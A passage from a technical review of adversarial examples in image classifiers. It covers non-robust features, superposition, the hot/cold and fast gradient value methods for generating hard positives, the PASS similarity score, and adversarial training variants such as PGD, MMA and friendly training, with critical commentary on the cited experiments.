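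Nakkiran also created a dataset with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand very large changes on this task. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, mislabelled almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so overfitting to the wrong labels had made it vulnerable.

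Engstrom and colleagues replied that some adversarial examples come from useful features and would remain even if a network's other faults were fixed, but that they had never claimed this of all adversarial examples. They see Nakkiran's examples as further evidence that useful features cause transfer, because the examples that a new network learned nothing from also failed to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use useful features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

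### Three features in two dimensions

Non-robust features are a property of the data, but the way a network stores features could also create weaknesses. A layer with two outputs can store two features at right angles to each other. To store more, it must give them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a layer stores three features (fur, wheels and leaves) as arrows of length 1 in a plane. It multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature in the image and adds up the results. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow. If the arrows are 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5, so

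reading for fur = fur − 0.5 · wheels − 0.5 · leaves

An image with fur of strength 1 and nothing else gives readings of 1 for fur and −0.5 each for wheels and leaves. A ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. This works well when few features are present at once. But an attacker can halve the reading for fur, without changing the fur itself, by adding wheels and leaves at a strength of 0.5 each.

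The most efficient attack changes all three strengths together. It moves the reading 1.22 times as far as a change of the same length could if each feature had its own dimension. For n features spread evenly over m dimensions, this factor is √(n/m), which is 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

The arrangement of the arrows matters as well as the number of features. With arrows 120 degrees apart, the strongest feature always has the highest reading, because the interference cancels when the readings are compared. Suppose instead that the arrow for fur is at 0 degrees, leaves at 45 and wheels at 90. Fur alone gives readings of 1 for fur, 0.71 for leaves and 0 for wheels. Adding wheels at a strength of 0.5 raises the reading for leaves to 1.06, so a network that picks the highest reading outputs "leaves" for an image that contains none.

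### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since networks store more features when each one is rare. The adversarial perturbations were 10% as long as the average input and were chosen to increase the reconstruction error. The networks generally became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which is another sign that the arrangement of features affects vulnerability.

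Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks tended to be less vulnerable than expected from their amount of superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study first released in October 2025, used a classification task in which the true class can be recalculated after any change. Each input lists the evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers and calculates a score for each class from them. Let w_s and w_t be the directions from which it reads the correct class and the target class. The most efficient attack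 then changes the evidence for any class i in proportion to

w_i · (w_t − w_s)

If all the directions are perpendicular and equally long, the attack changes the evidence only for the two classes involved. With superposition, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. Projected gradient descent found attacks that had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's prediction. This agreement is more a check on the mathematics than evidence about causes, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and the attack follows gradients.

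Removing the superposition is a better test of cause. When m equalled k, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's prediction also altered the correct class.

The toy networks also show how interference could explain transfer. Stevinson and colleagues varied which features tended to occur together and compared networks trained from different random starting points. When the features were unrelated, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when features occurred in pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all the classes led the networks to nearly identical arrangements.

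*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) combines superposition with the idea of non-robust features. It repeats Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment with 30 features multiplied by 6 and 70 multiplied by 0.2, and treats the 70 weak features as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained network needed less superposition.

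The result follows closely from how Elimadi set up the data. The attack's length was at least about five times the value of a single weak feature, and leaving out all 70 weak features adds very little to the reconstruction error. The task also has no labels, so it cannot show whether adversarial training drops faint features that help classify photographs.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few features chosen from a long learned list. They expected more superposition to make the output harder to rebuild. On ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders rebuilt it better for adversarially trained versions. This fits the toy results, but a layer whose output varied in fewer directions could also be easier to rebuild,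 however much its features overlap.

They also counted how many features adversarial examples activated. In the last stage of ResNet18, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by adding many interfering features. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Any unusual input might activate more features in an autoencoder, so the count alone does not show that the extra features caused the errors.

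Stevinson and colleagues studied vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used the overlap between class directions to predict how the scores of classes not involved in the attack would change. They then compared the prediction with the perturbation's effect on those scores, calculated from the pixel gradients.

| Data | Narrowest layer | Correlation | Layer with one dimension per class | Correlation |
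|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.61 | 100 | 0.34 |

In a CIFAR-10 transformer without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between classes therefore influences which perturbations an attack finds. However, some correlation is built in because the scores of classes with similar final-layer weights necessarily rise and fall together. A correlation in side effects also does not show that the overlap made the attacks possible.

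### Sufficient and necessary causes

Each of these causes can produce adversarial examples without the others. A linear classifier that relies on the faint pattern in dog and cat pictures is vulnerable even though it has only one weight vector and no superposition. Nakkiran's black and white images have no faint useful patterns, but overfitting still made a network trained on them vulnerable. In the task with k classes, a network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, but compression alone created them.

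Neither non-robust features nor superposition is therefore necessary for adversarial examples, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. Their CIFAR-10 transformers remained vulnerable with ten dimensions for ten classes, so adversarial examples don't require a final layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Earlier layers may still have stored many features in superposition.

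For real photographs, the evidence for non-robust features is stronger than the evidence for superposition, because the relabelling experiment showed that standard perturbations contain information that helps classify unaltered images. We don't know how much superposition contributes. Measuring its contribution would require changing the superposition in an image classifier without changing much else, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to do that. Narrowing a layer comes closest, but it also lowered the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy on clean images from 89.3% to 58.7%.

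## Generating hard positives by extending adversarial perturbations

Engineers can make new training images by changing existing ones in directions to which a network is sensitive, whatever causes that sensitivity. In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues proposed changing each image in many such directions, continuing past the point where the network first misclassifies it, and training the network on the resulting hard positives.

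### Why go past the nearest error

Earlier methods looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The resulting image lies just across the decision boundary, so the network can learn to classify it correctly by moving the boundary slightly. To learn an image further along the same line, the network must move the boundary further, and images along other lines require it to move the boundary on other sides. Rozsa and colleagues expected this to correct boundaries that fit the training images too tightly.

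Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 10 higher than the wrong one, and this lead falls linearly as the image is perturbed, reaching zero at the boundary. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image's influence on the boundary during training is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong class. This probability is about 0.005% for the original image, 50% at the boundary and 62% at 1.05 times the distance to the boundary. Since it can't exceed 100%, moving an image past the boundary can at most double the influence it has there. The extra distance matters more later in training, because the further image is still misclassified after the network has learned to classify the nearer one correctly.

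### Fast gradient value

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, including background pixels that hardly affect the loss. Rozsa and colleagues instead used the gradient itself as the perturbation, η, and called this fast gradient value:

η = ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)

This concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the image that matter most to the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on images altered by a scaled gradient. This improved accuracy much less than the sign method did, perhaps because the examples were easier to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues also accounted for how the perturbation would change with the weights during training, whereas Rozsa and colleagues trained on a fixed set of altered images.

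### The hot/cold method

Fast gradient value gives only one direction per image. The hot/cold method gives one for every wrong class. It works on the scores that the network computes just before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. The attacker chooses a wrong class as "hot" and treats the correct class as "cold", then builds a list with one entry per class:

- hot class: the absolute value of its current score
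- cold class: minus its current score
- every other class: 0

Suppose the scores for a photograph of a dog are 6 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and −1 for "truck". With "cat" as the hot class, the list is (−6, 2, 0). With "truck", it is (−6, 0, 1). Backpropagation turns the list into a change for each pixel by multiplying each entry by the pixel's effect on that score and adding the products. If brightening a pixel lowers the dog score at a rate of 0.1 and raises the cat score at a rate of 0.3, its change towards "cat" is (−6)(−0.1) + 2(0.3) = 1.2, so the pixel gets brighter. Rozsa and colleagues note that other positive and negative values would also work, but the ones used here match the scale of the scores.

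For comparison, moving along the gradient of the loss lowers the correct class's score and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. In this example, the weights are proportional to (−1, 0.95, 0.05), so almost all of the increase goes to "cat". The table shows how far the image has to move in each direction if the scores change linearly and their gradients are perpendicular and of length 1.

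| Direction | Weights for dog, cat, truck | Distance to the first error | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | −1, 1, 0 | 2.83 | cat |
| Fast gradient value | −1, 0.95, 0.05 | 2.83 | cat |
| Hot/cold towards "cat" | −6, 2, 0 | 3.16 | cat |
| Hot/cold towards "truck" | −6, 0, 1 | 4.06 | cat |

The direction towards "truck" lowers the dog score so quickly that the cat score becomes the highest before the truck score does. The two hot/cold directions are only 21 degrees apart because both mostly lower the dog score, so nine hot/cold directions can be much less varied than nine perpendicular ones. But the image is sometimes classified as the chosen class. In one MNIST example, a 9 became a 4 when the hot class was the one with the second-highest score, and a 2 when it was the one with the third-highest.

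### From a direction to a hard positive

Once a direction is fixed, Rozsa and colleagues search along it in three stages:

1. Add the direction to the image at increasing strengths, with growing steps, until the label changes.
2. Repeatedly halve the last interval to find the smallest strength that changes the label.
3. Multiply this minimal perturbation by a constant, such as 1.05 or 1.10, to make a hard positive.

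If the predicted label is still correct at strength 4 and wrong at 8, for example, the search next tries 6. If the search ends at 5.2, scaling by 1.05 gives a strength of 5.46. All finished images have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. The hard positive keeps the original image's label, so the scaling must stop while the image still shows that class.

### A perceptual limit

To set this limit, Rozsa and colleagues introduced the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). It first aligns the altered image x̃ with the original x, using a homography, which can shift, rotate, stretch or tilt the picture as if the camera had moved. It then compares the two with the structural similarity index (SSIM):

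PASS(x̃, x) = SSIM(ψ(x̃, x), x)

Here ψ(x̃, x) is the aligned image. Identical images score 1. SSIM compares small patches of the two images, 11 by 11 pixels each, and averages the results. For each patch, it multiplies three factors:

- brightness: 2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)
- contrast: 2σₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)
- structure: σₓᵧ / (σₓσᵧ)

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations, and σₓᵧ is their covariance. The formula omits the small constants that prevent division by zero.

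If independent noise with standard deviation s is added to a patch with standard deviation σ, the product of the last two factors is about 1/(1 + s²/(2σ²)). This is 0.67 when s = σ and 0.18 when s = 3σ. The same noise therefore lowers PASS most in plain areas, where people also notice it most easily. This is why the sign method, which also alters the background, scores badly.

Rozsa and colleagues require an adversarial image to have a PASS of at least some threshold τ and to be the closest such image that the network mislabels. A hard positive must meet the same kind of threshold but need not be the closest. The right value of τ depends on the dataset and the network. The table shows their results for one photograph of a goldfish, with lengths converted to a scale where full brightness is 1.

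| Direction | L2 length, GoogLeNet | PASS, GoogLeNet | L2 length, ResNet-152 | PASS, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 32 | 0.341 | 6.1 | 0.917 |
| Fast gradient value | 18 | 0.663 | 2.4 | 0.983 |
| Hot/cold, highest-scoring wrong class | 2.4 | 0.986 | 1.6 | 0.992 |
| Hot/cold, 13th-highest wrong class | 3.1 | 0.975 | 0.8 | 0.997 |

The first two GoogLeNet images counted as failures because their PASS was too low. On ResNet-152, targeting the 13th class caused an error at half the distance needed when targeting the first, so the class with the next-highest score does not always give the shortest distance to an error.

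Rozsa and colleagues report no test with people, so PASS has not been shown to match human judgement of these images. PASS also compares an image only with its original and does not check whether the image still shows the same class. The alignment step probably made little difference here, because hot/cold perturbations add patterns to an image without moving it.

### Results on MNIST

Rozsa and colleagues trained three LeNet networks on MNIST for 10,000 steps. They then fine-tuned each one three times, for 20,000 more steps, on each of several kinds of altered digit. They tested the networks on the 10,000 ordinary test digits and on 70,000 stored adversarial images and hard positives kept out of training. The ± figures show the variation between networks.

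| Images used for further training | Error on MNIST test digits | Error on stored adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Hot/cold, all nine wrong classes, scaled by 1.05 | 0.673% ± 0.035 | 14.85% |
| Hot/cold, all nine wrong classes | 0.683% ± 0.057 | 21.10% |
| One million random variations (InfiMNIST) | 0.697% ± 0.021 | 48.35% |
| Fast gradient value | 0.697% ± 0.031 | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold, five highest-scoring wrong classes | 0.723% ± 0.047 | 21.52% |
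| The same five, using only the signs | 0.733% ± 0.032 | 29.29% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.790% ± 0.122 | 31.06% |
| None | 0.937% ± 0.110 | 64.21% |

The best method removed 28% of the errors on ordinary digits, or about 26 errors per 10,000. Almost none of this came from the scaling itself, which lowered the error rate only from 0.683% to 0.673%. That is a difference of one test digit, well within the variation between networks.

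Scaling had a clearer effect on the stored adversarial images, lowering the error from 21.10% to 14.85%. Using the raw derivatives instead of their signs lowered the error by nearly 8 points. Going from five target classes to nine lowered it by only 0.4 points, which fits the idea that many hot/cold directions overlap.

Another experiment grouped the training images by PASS:

| PASS of the training images | Error on MNIST test digits | Error on stored adversarial images |
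|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 2.32% | 8.28% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.34% | 5.17% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.03% | 6.30% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.82% | 8.13% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.14% | 13.90% |

Images with the highest PASS gave the least protection, which supports using larger perturbations. But only images with a PASS between 0.8 and 0.9 lowered the error on ordinary digits below that of the original networks. Larger perturbations improved robustness to the stored images but increasingly reduced accuracy on ordinary digits. PASS depends on the type of perturbation as well as its length, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

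### Random variations as an alternative

InfiMNIST is a tool that makes new digits by slightly shifting, rotating or stretching existing ones and adding noise. Rozsa and colleagues tested the original LeNets on a million of these digits and found that the networks mislabelled only about 2.2%. They conclude that guessing and checking can take a prohibitive amount of computation, but it takes a modest amount on MNIST. About one in 45 of the digits is a hard positive, and each guess takes a single pass through the network, while the hot/cold search needs a gradient and then several passes for every image. Guessing would take more computation with a network that makes fewer errors on such variations.

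The stronger argument for gradients is that each training image helped more. Training on the 37,663 fast gradient value images gave the same accuracy on ordinary digits as training on a million random variations. The two hot/cold sets that covered all nine wrong classes had about 340,000 images each, and their slightly better accuracy could be due to chance.

### Stored images and missing controls

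The figures for the stored images overstate how much more robust the networks became. Rozsa and colleagues made these images for the three original LeNets and tested every network on all of them. If each original LeNet supplied a third of the images and mislabelled all of its own, their average error of 64.21% means that each mislabelled about 46% of the images made for the other two. A newly trained LeNet would probably have a similar error rate on the stored images, even without special training. Training on random variations gave an error of 48.35%, which is close to that rate, so it seems to have provided little or no protection. Training on scaled hot/cold images gave an error of 14.85%, which is still far below 46%.

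The stored set also favours hot/cold training, because 12 of its 14 types of image came from hot/cold directions. Two of these types were scaled by 1.05 or 1.10, which may explain part of the benefit of training on scaled images.

Rozsa and colleagues did not report new attacks on the fine-tuned networks. Training moves the boundary, and testing a stored image shows only whether the boundary has moved past that one point. A new attack could find another error just as close. They also list Goodfellow and colleagues' 17.9% for comparison, but that figure comes from a maxout network and a single type of attack, so it can't be compared directly with 14.85%.

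The experiment also lacks a control trained equally long on clean digits. The fine-tuned networks had three times as many training steps as the original LeNets, and the extra steps alone might have removed some errors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues included such a control in a similar experiment. Five more passes through clean data left their LeNet's error at 1%, while five passes through DeepFool examples lowered it to 0.8%. They also ran new attacks on the fine-tuned MNIST networks, which required perturbations about 50% larger. Doubling or tripling the perturbations used in training made a network less robust, perhaps because some digits had really changed class, but a scaling factor of 1.05 is far smaller.

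### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned a public version of GoogLeNet. They took 15 correctly labelled images from each of the 1,000 classes and altered each one towards 20 different wrong classes. About 250,000 of the 300,000 resulting images had a PASS above 0.99, and they added these to the 1.28 million original training images. They do not describe scaling the perturbations beyond the minimal size, so this experiment tests the effect of varying their direction more than the effect of enlarging them.

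After about 25 passes through the data, the error rate on validation images was 30.552%. The top-5 error rate, which counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 10.604%. In a later paper, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) measured the original network's error rates at 31.070% and 10.856%. The error rates therefore fell by about 0.52 and 0.25 percentage points.

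The 2016 hard-positive paper instead reports the gain per added image, as 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ percentage points. For 250,000 images, that would total 52 points, more than the network's entire error rate. Dividing the actual gain by 250,000 gives 2.07 × 10⁻⁶ percentage points, so the printed figure is 100 times too large. The top-5 figure has the same error.

Rozsa and colleagues compare this gain with the benefit of using several crops, or sections, of each image. Their figures for crops are also 100 times too large, so the errors cancel out and hard positives still appear about 13 times as effective per image as ten crops. But the comparison is invalid because the crops were used in testing, not as extra training images. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the source of the crop results, averaged the network's predictions over 10 or 144 crops of each test image.

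Extra training could also explain some of the gain. According to the readme that Debian distributes with the model, its developers trained it for 60 passes through the data, compared with 250 in the original training settings. Without a control trained for 25 more passes on clean images, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the hard positives. Rozsa and colleagues don't report testing the fine-tuned GoogLeNet on adversarial images, so we can't judge its robustness from this experiment.

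### Later use in attacks and explanations

Later work used the hot/cold method mainly to attack networks. Rozsa, Günther and Boult applied it to eight ImageNet networks, targeting the highest-scoring wrong class, and caused misclassifications for nearly every image. These examples transferred to other networks less often than those from the sign method. Of the sign examples made for VGG-16, 29% also fooled VGG-19, whereas no transfer rate between two networks exceeded 10% for hot/cold or fast gradient value. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that the sign method's examples transfer better partly because it also changes unimportant pixels.

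The group then extended the idea to deeper layers in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016). Their layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS) chooses a target t for the network's internal values at some layer, often the values produced by another image. It then repeatedly changes the pixels to reduce

½ ||t − f(x)||²

where f(x) is the list of current values at that layer. Each step changes no pixel value by more than one brightness level. The hot/cold list gives a direction to push the scores, while the LOTS target is a set of values to reach. On a face recognition network, LOTS altered pictures of 12 people to match each of about 2,600 identities, and failed for only 41 to 45 identities per person. Systems that recognised faces by comparing the network's internal features were even easier to fool.

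*Adversarial Robustness* (2017) applies LOTS to the scores before softmax. LOTS can use any example of the desired class as its target, and *JMA* (2024) improves on this by calculating which target needs the smallest perturbation. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) adapts LOTS to explain a network's decisions. It alters an image for up to 500 steps to lower the score of its class, then blurs the pixel changes into a map of the regions that matter most. Like fast gradient value, the method keeps the differences in gradient between pixels.

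### Hard positives that need no attack

The same group also found ordinary photographs that behave like hard positives. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) describes "natural adversarial images", which a network mislabels until a small perturbation corrects the label. In one example, the network labelled a man as a woman. Such images made up nearly 73% of the training images that the facial attribute networks got wrong. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) found that many of these images stayed misclassified after further training, even though a small change to the network's weights might correct them.

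### A training method without altered images

In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) also propose a way to make networks robust without altered images. They note that adversarial examples take a lot of computation to make and that training on one type may not protect against another. They suggest that ordinary training leaves images close to the boundary because an image has little influence on the weights once the network labels it correctly. Hard positives restore that influence by making the image difficult again. BANG (batch adjusted network gradients) instead increases the influence of correctly labeled images without altering them.

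For each group of images processed together, BANG compares the size g of an image's gradient with the largest gradient G in the group. It multiplies the image's gradient by

(G/g)^(ε(1 − g/G))

where ε sets how strongly to balance them. With ε = 0.8, an image whose gradient is a hundredth of the largest has its gradient multiplied by about 38. On MNIST, one of 169 combinations of settings reached an error of 0.68%, almost the same as the best result with hard positives. This network also had a dropout layer, which randomly switches off units during training, and its error was already 0.84% without BANG.

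New attacks on the BANG networks show why stored images are not enough to test robustness. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method fell from about 90% to between 1.5% and 4.5%, but nearly all its failures occurred because the gradient of the loss was exactly zero. The hot/cold method, which follows the scores instead of the loss, still found an error for 94 to 99% of the digits, but its perturbations became much more visible. Their average PASS fell from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.64, so BANG had moved the errors further away in the directions that this attack searched.

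## Larger perturbations in training and whether the label survives

Rozsa and colleagues' hard positives lie only 5 or 10% past the decision boundary. Most later training methods instead fix the largest perturbation that the network should withstand, then train on the worst image within that limit, which can be many times further from the original than the boundary is. A larger limit should push errors further from photographs, but it also makes the altered image less likely to still show the class on its label.

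### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label and J for the loss. The perturbation δ may change each pixel value by at most e. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If the expression gets close to zero, hardly any image has an adversarial example within the limit, whatever method an attacker uses. Earlier defences usually targeted one particular attack.

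The inner maximum has no exact solution for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the attack starts at a random point within 8/255 of the image and takes seven steps of 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's signs. After each step, it moves any pixel value that has changed by more than 8/255 back to that limit. Training then updates the weights using the loss at the final image. Danskin's theorem implies that this update also lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

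The attack was checked by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation limit, yet the loss was nearly the same at all of them. A much higher maximum could still exist at an isolated point, but gradient attacks would be unlikely to find it. Some of the successful perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image, and would have lowered the loss if it were linear over the whole range.

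A network trained on one-step attacks at this limit learned to recognise the narrow set of patterns that the fast gradient sign method produces, and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Small networks trained against this stronger attack ended up giving every image the same label. Larger networks did much better. The best one for CIFAR-10 labelled 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack, though its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack.

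### One limit for every image

The same limit can be too small for one image and too large for another. For example, a classifier might look only at a picture's average brightness, from 0 to 1, and answer "night" below some threshold and "day" above it. The correct threshold is 0.5, and the training set has two night pictures, with brightness 0.2 and 0.4, and one day picture, with brightness 0.8. An attacker who can change every pixel value by e can change the average by e. The table shows which thresholds protect the most pictures.

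| Limit e | Best thresholds | Pictures protected | Errors on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.75 | all three | none, if the threshold is 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.65 | all three | day pictures between 0.5 and at least 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.85 or higher | the two night pictures | also the day picture used in training |

At a limit of 0.15, all three pictures keep their labels under attack, but the picture at 0.4 has forced the threshold past the correct value, so the classifier now calls some new day pictures "night". At a limit of 0.45, no threshold classifies all three pictures correctly under attack, and the classifier that scores best under attack gets one of them wrong even without an attack. For real images, the limit also has an absolute ceiling because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture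 into the same uniform grey.

Training becomes difficult long before that. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) compared several perturbation limits on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under attacks of three sizes. The last two rows are for the paper's own method, which treats the limit only as a maximum.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
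| Fixed limit, 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed limit, 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed limit, 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Limit growing from 0 to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, maximum 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, maximum 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

Doubling the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points and did not improve accuracy against attacks of 8/255. At 24/255, the network did no better than guessing. When the limit grew from zero over the first 50 passes through the data, training at 24/255 partly succeeded. The earlier failure therefore came largely from training on such large perturbations from the start. The loss of clean accuracy remained, as one would expect if some of the training requirements conflict.

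### Setting the distance for each image

In the brightness example, separate limits of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 for the three pictures would leave 0.5 as the only threshold that protects them all. These are the pictures' distances from the correct boundary, which nobody knows for photographs. Ding and colleagues use the distance to the network's own current boundary instead. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, treats each image as follows:

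1. If the network mislabels the image, train on the unaltered image.
2. Otherwise, run an attack, then search back or forth along its direction for the point where the label changes.
3. Train on the image at that point, with the original label, unless it is already further away than a set maximum.

The search is much like the one Rozsa and colleagues used, but without scaling past the boundary. Scaling is less necessary here because the method finds a new boundary point each time it returns to the image, so the training images move outwards together with the boundary.

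Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary away from the image, as long as the step is small enough. Training at a greater distance has no such guarantee. Suppose that, along some line from an image, the wrong class's score passes the correct class's score at a distance of 2 and is 6 points higher at a distance of 8. An update that trains on the further point could lower the loss there by cutting the gap from 6 to 5, yet make the image easier to attack by moving the crossing point from 2 to 1.5.

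This seems to happen in practice. Ding and colleagues tracked the L2 distance of 500 training images from the decision boundary. After training with a fixed perturbation limit of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, while others had moved well beyond 2.5. With MMA training, 20.4% were within 0.05. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) address the same problem in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* by calculating how fast the boundary moves relative to each image.

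MMA training is also much less sensitive to the chosen maximum, and it kept 84.4% clean accuracy even at 32/255. At the usual limit of 8/255, however, it was less robust than TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that penalizes any difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. A TRADES network with about the same clean accuracy got 52.9% right under attack, compared with 47.2% for MMA. MMA was more robust only at 16/255 and above.

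### Stopping the attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, make the training images milder by stopping the attack early. Their method, friendly adversarial training, runs projected gradient descent until the predicted label changes, allows up to three more steps, and trains on the resulting image, which lies just past the decision boundary. If the predicted label never changes, the attack runs all its steps and the image ends up at the perturbation limit.

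They argue that a full attack often pushes an image far into the region the network assigns to another class. To show this, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of one of its inner layers. The clean images formed two separate groups. After a full attack the groups were thoroughly mixed, but after an interrupted attack they mostly stayed apart. A network needs a far more complicated boundary to fit the mixed groups.

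Interrupting the attack also saves computation and makes the training images harder as the network improves. Early in training, one or two steps are enough to change the predicted label. Later, the attack needs more steps, so the images gradually move farther from the originals without a preset schedule.

On a large CIFAR-10 network, friendly training reached 89.3% on clean images and 46.1% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the standard method. Ordinary training gives about 95% on clean images, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy. Later tests with stronger attacks also show a small trade-off. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) for two perturbation limits in training.

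| Training | Limit | Clean | Attacks of 8/255 | Attacks of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| Standard | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

At the smaller limit, friendly training gained about 3 points on clean images and lost about half a point under attack, which most users would accept. At the larger limit, it gained 10 points on clean images but lost nearly 4 under the largest attacks. TRADES with a limit of 16/255 did worse on every measure than TRADES with a limit of 8/255, even against attacks of the size used in its training.

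### Helper examples with a wrong label

Both MMA and friendly training keep correctly labelled images from going too far out. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, add images that lie further out and give them a different label. They had found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary unnecessarily far along some adversarial directions, into regions that belong to neighbouring classes, which lowers clean accuracy.

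Their helper examples stop this movement. Each one lies beyond the usual adversarial example in the same direction, and its label comes from a network trained in the ordinary way. In the brightness example, the night picture at 0.4 might produce an adversarial example at 0.55 labelled "night" and a helper at 0.7 labelled "day". The threshold then has to stay between 0.55 and 0.7, even if the training set contains no real day picture nearby. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes the method as TRADES with one more term in the loss.

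Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. They call the helpers wrongly labelled, and the labels are weak evidence of what the pictures show, since an ordinary network easily mislabels an altered image. A person might still see the original class in many of the helpers. If so, the method gives up those images as hard positives to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, which may be acceptable as long as the hard positives lie outside the range of perturbations that the network has to withstand.

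### When the class changes but the answer does not

The usual adversarial example exposes a network that is too sensitive, because the network's answer changes when the class does not. A network can also be too invariant and keep the same answer after an attacker changes the class. For example, an attacker can brighten the night picture from 0.4 to 0.52, which makes it a day picture, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 still labels it "night".

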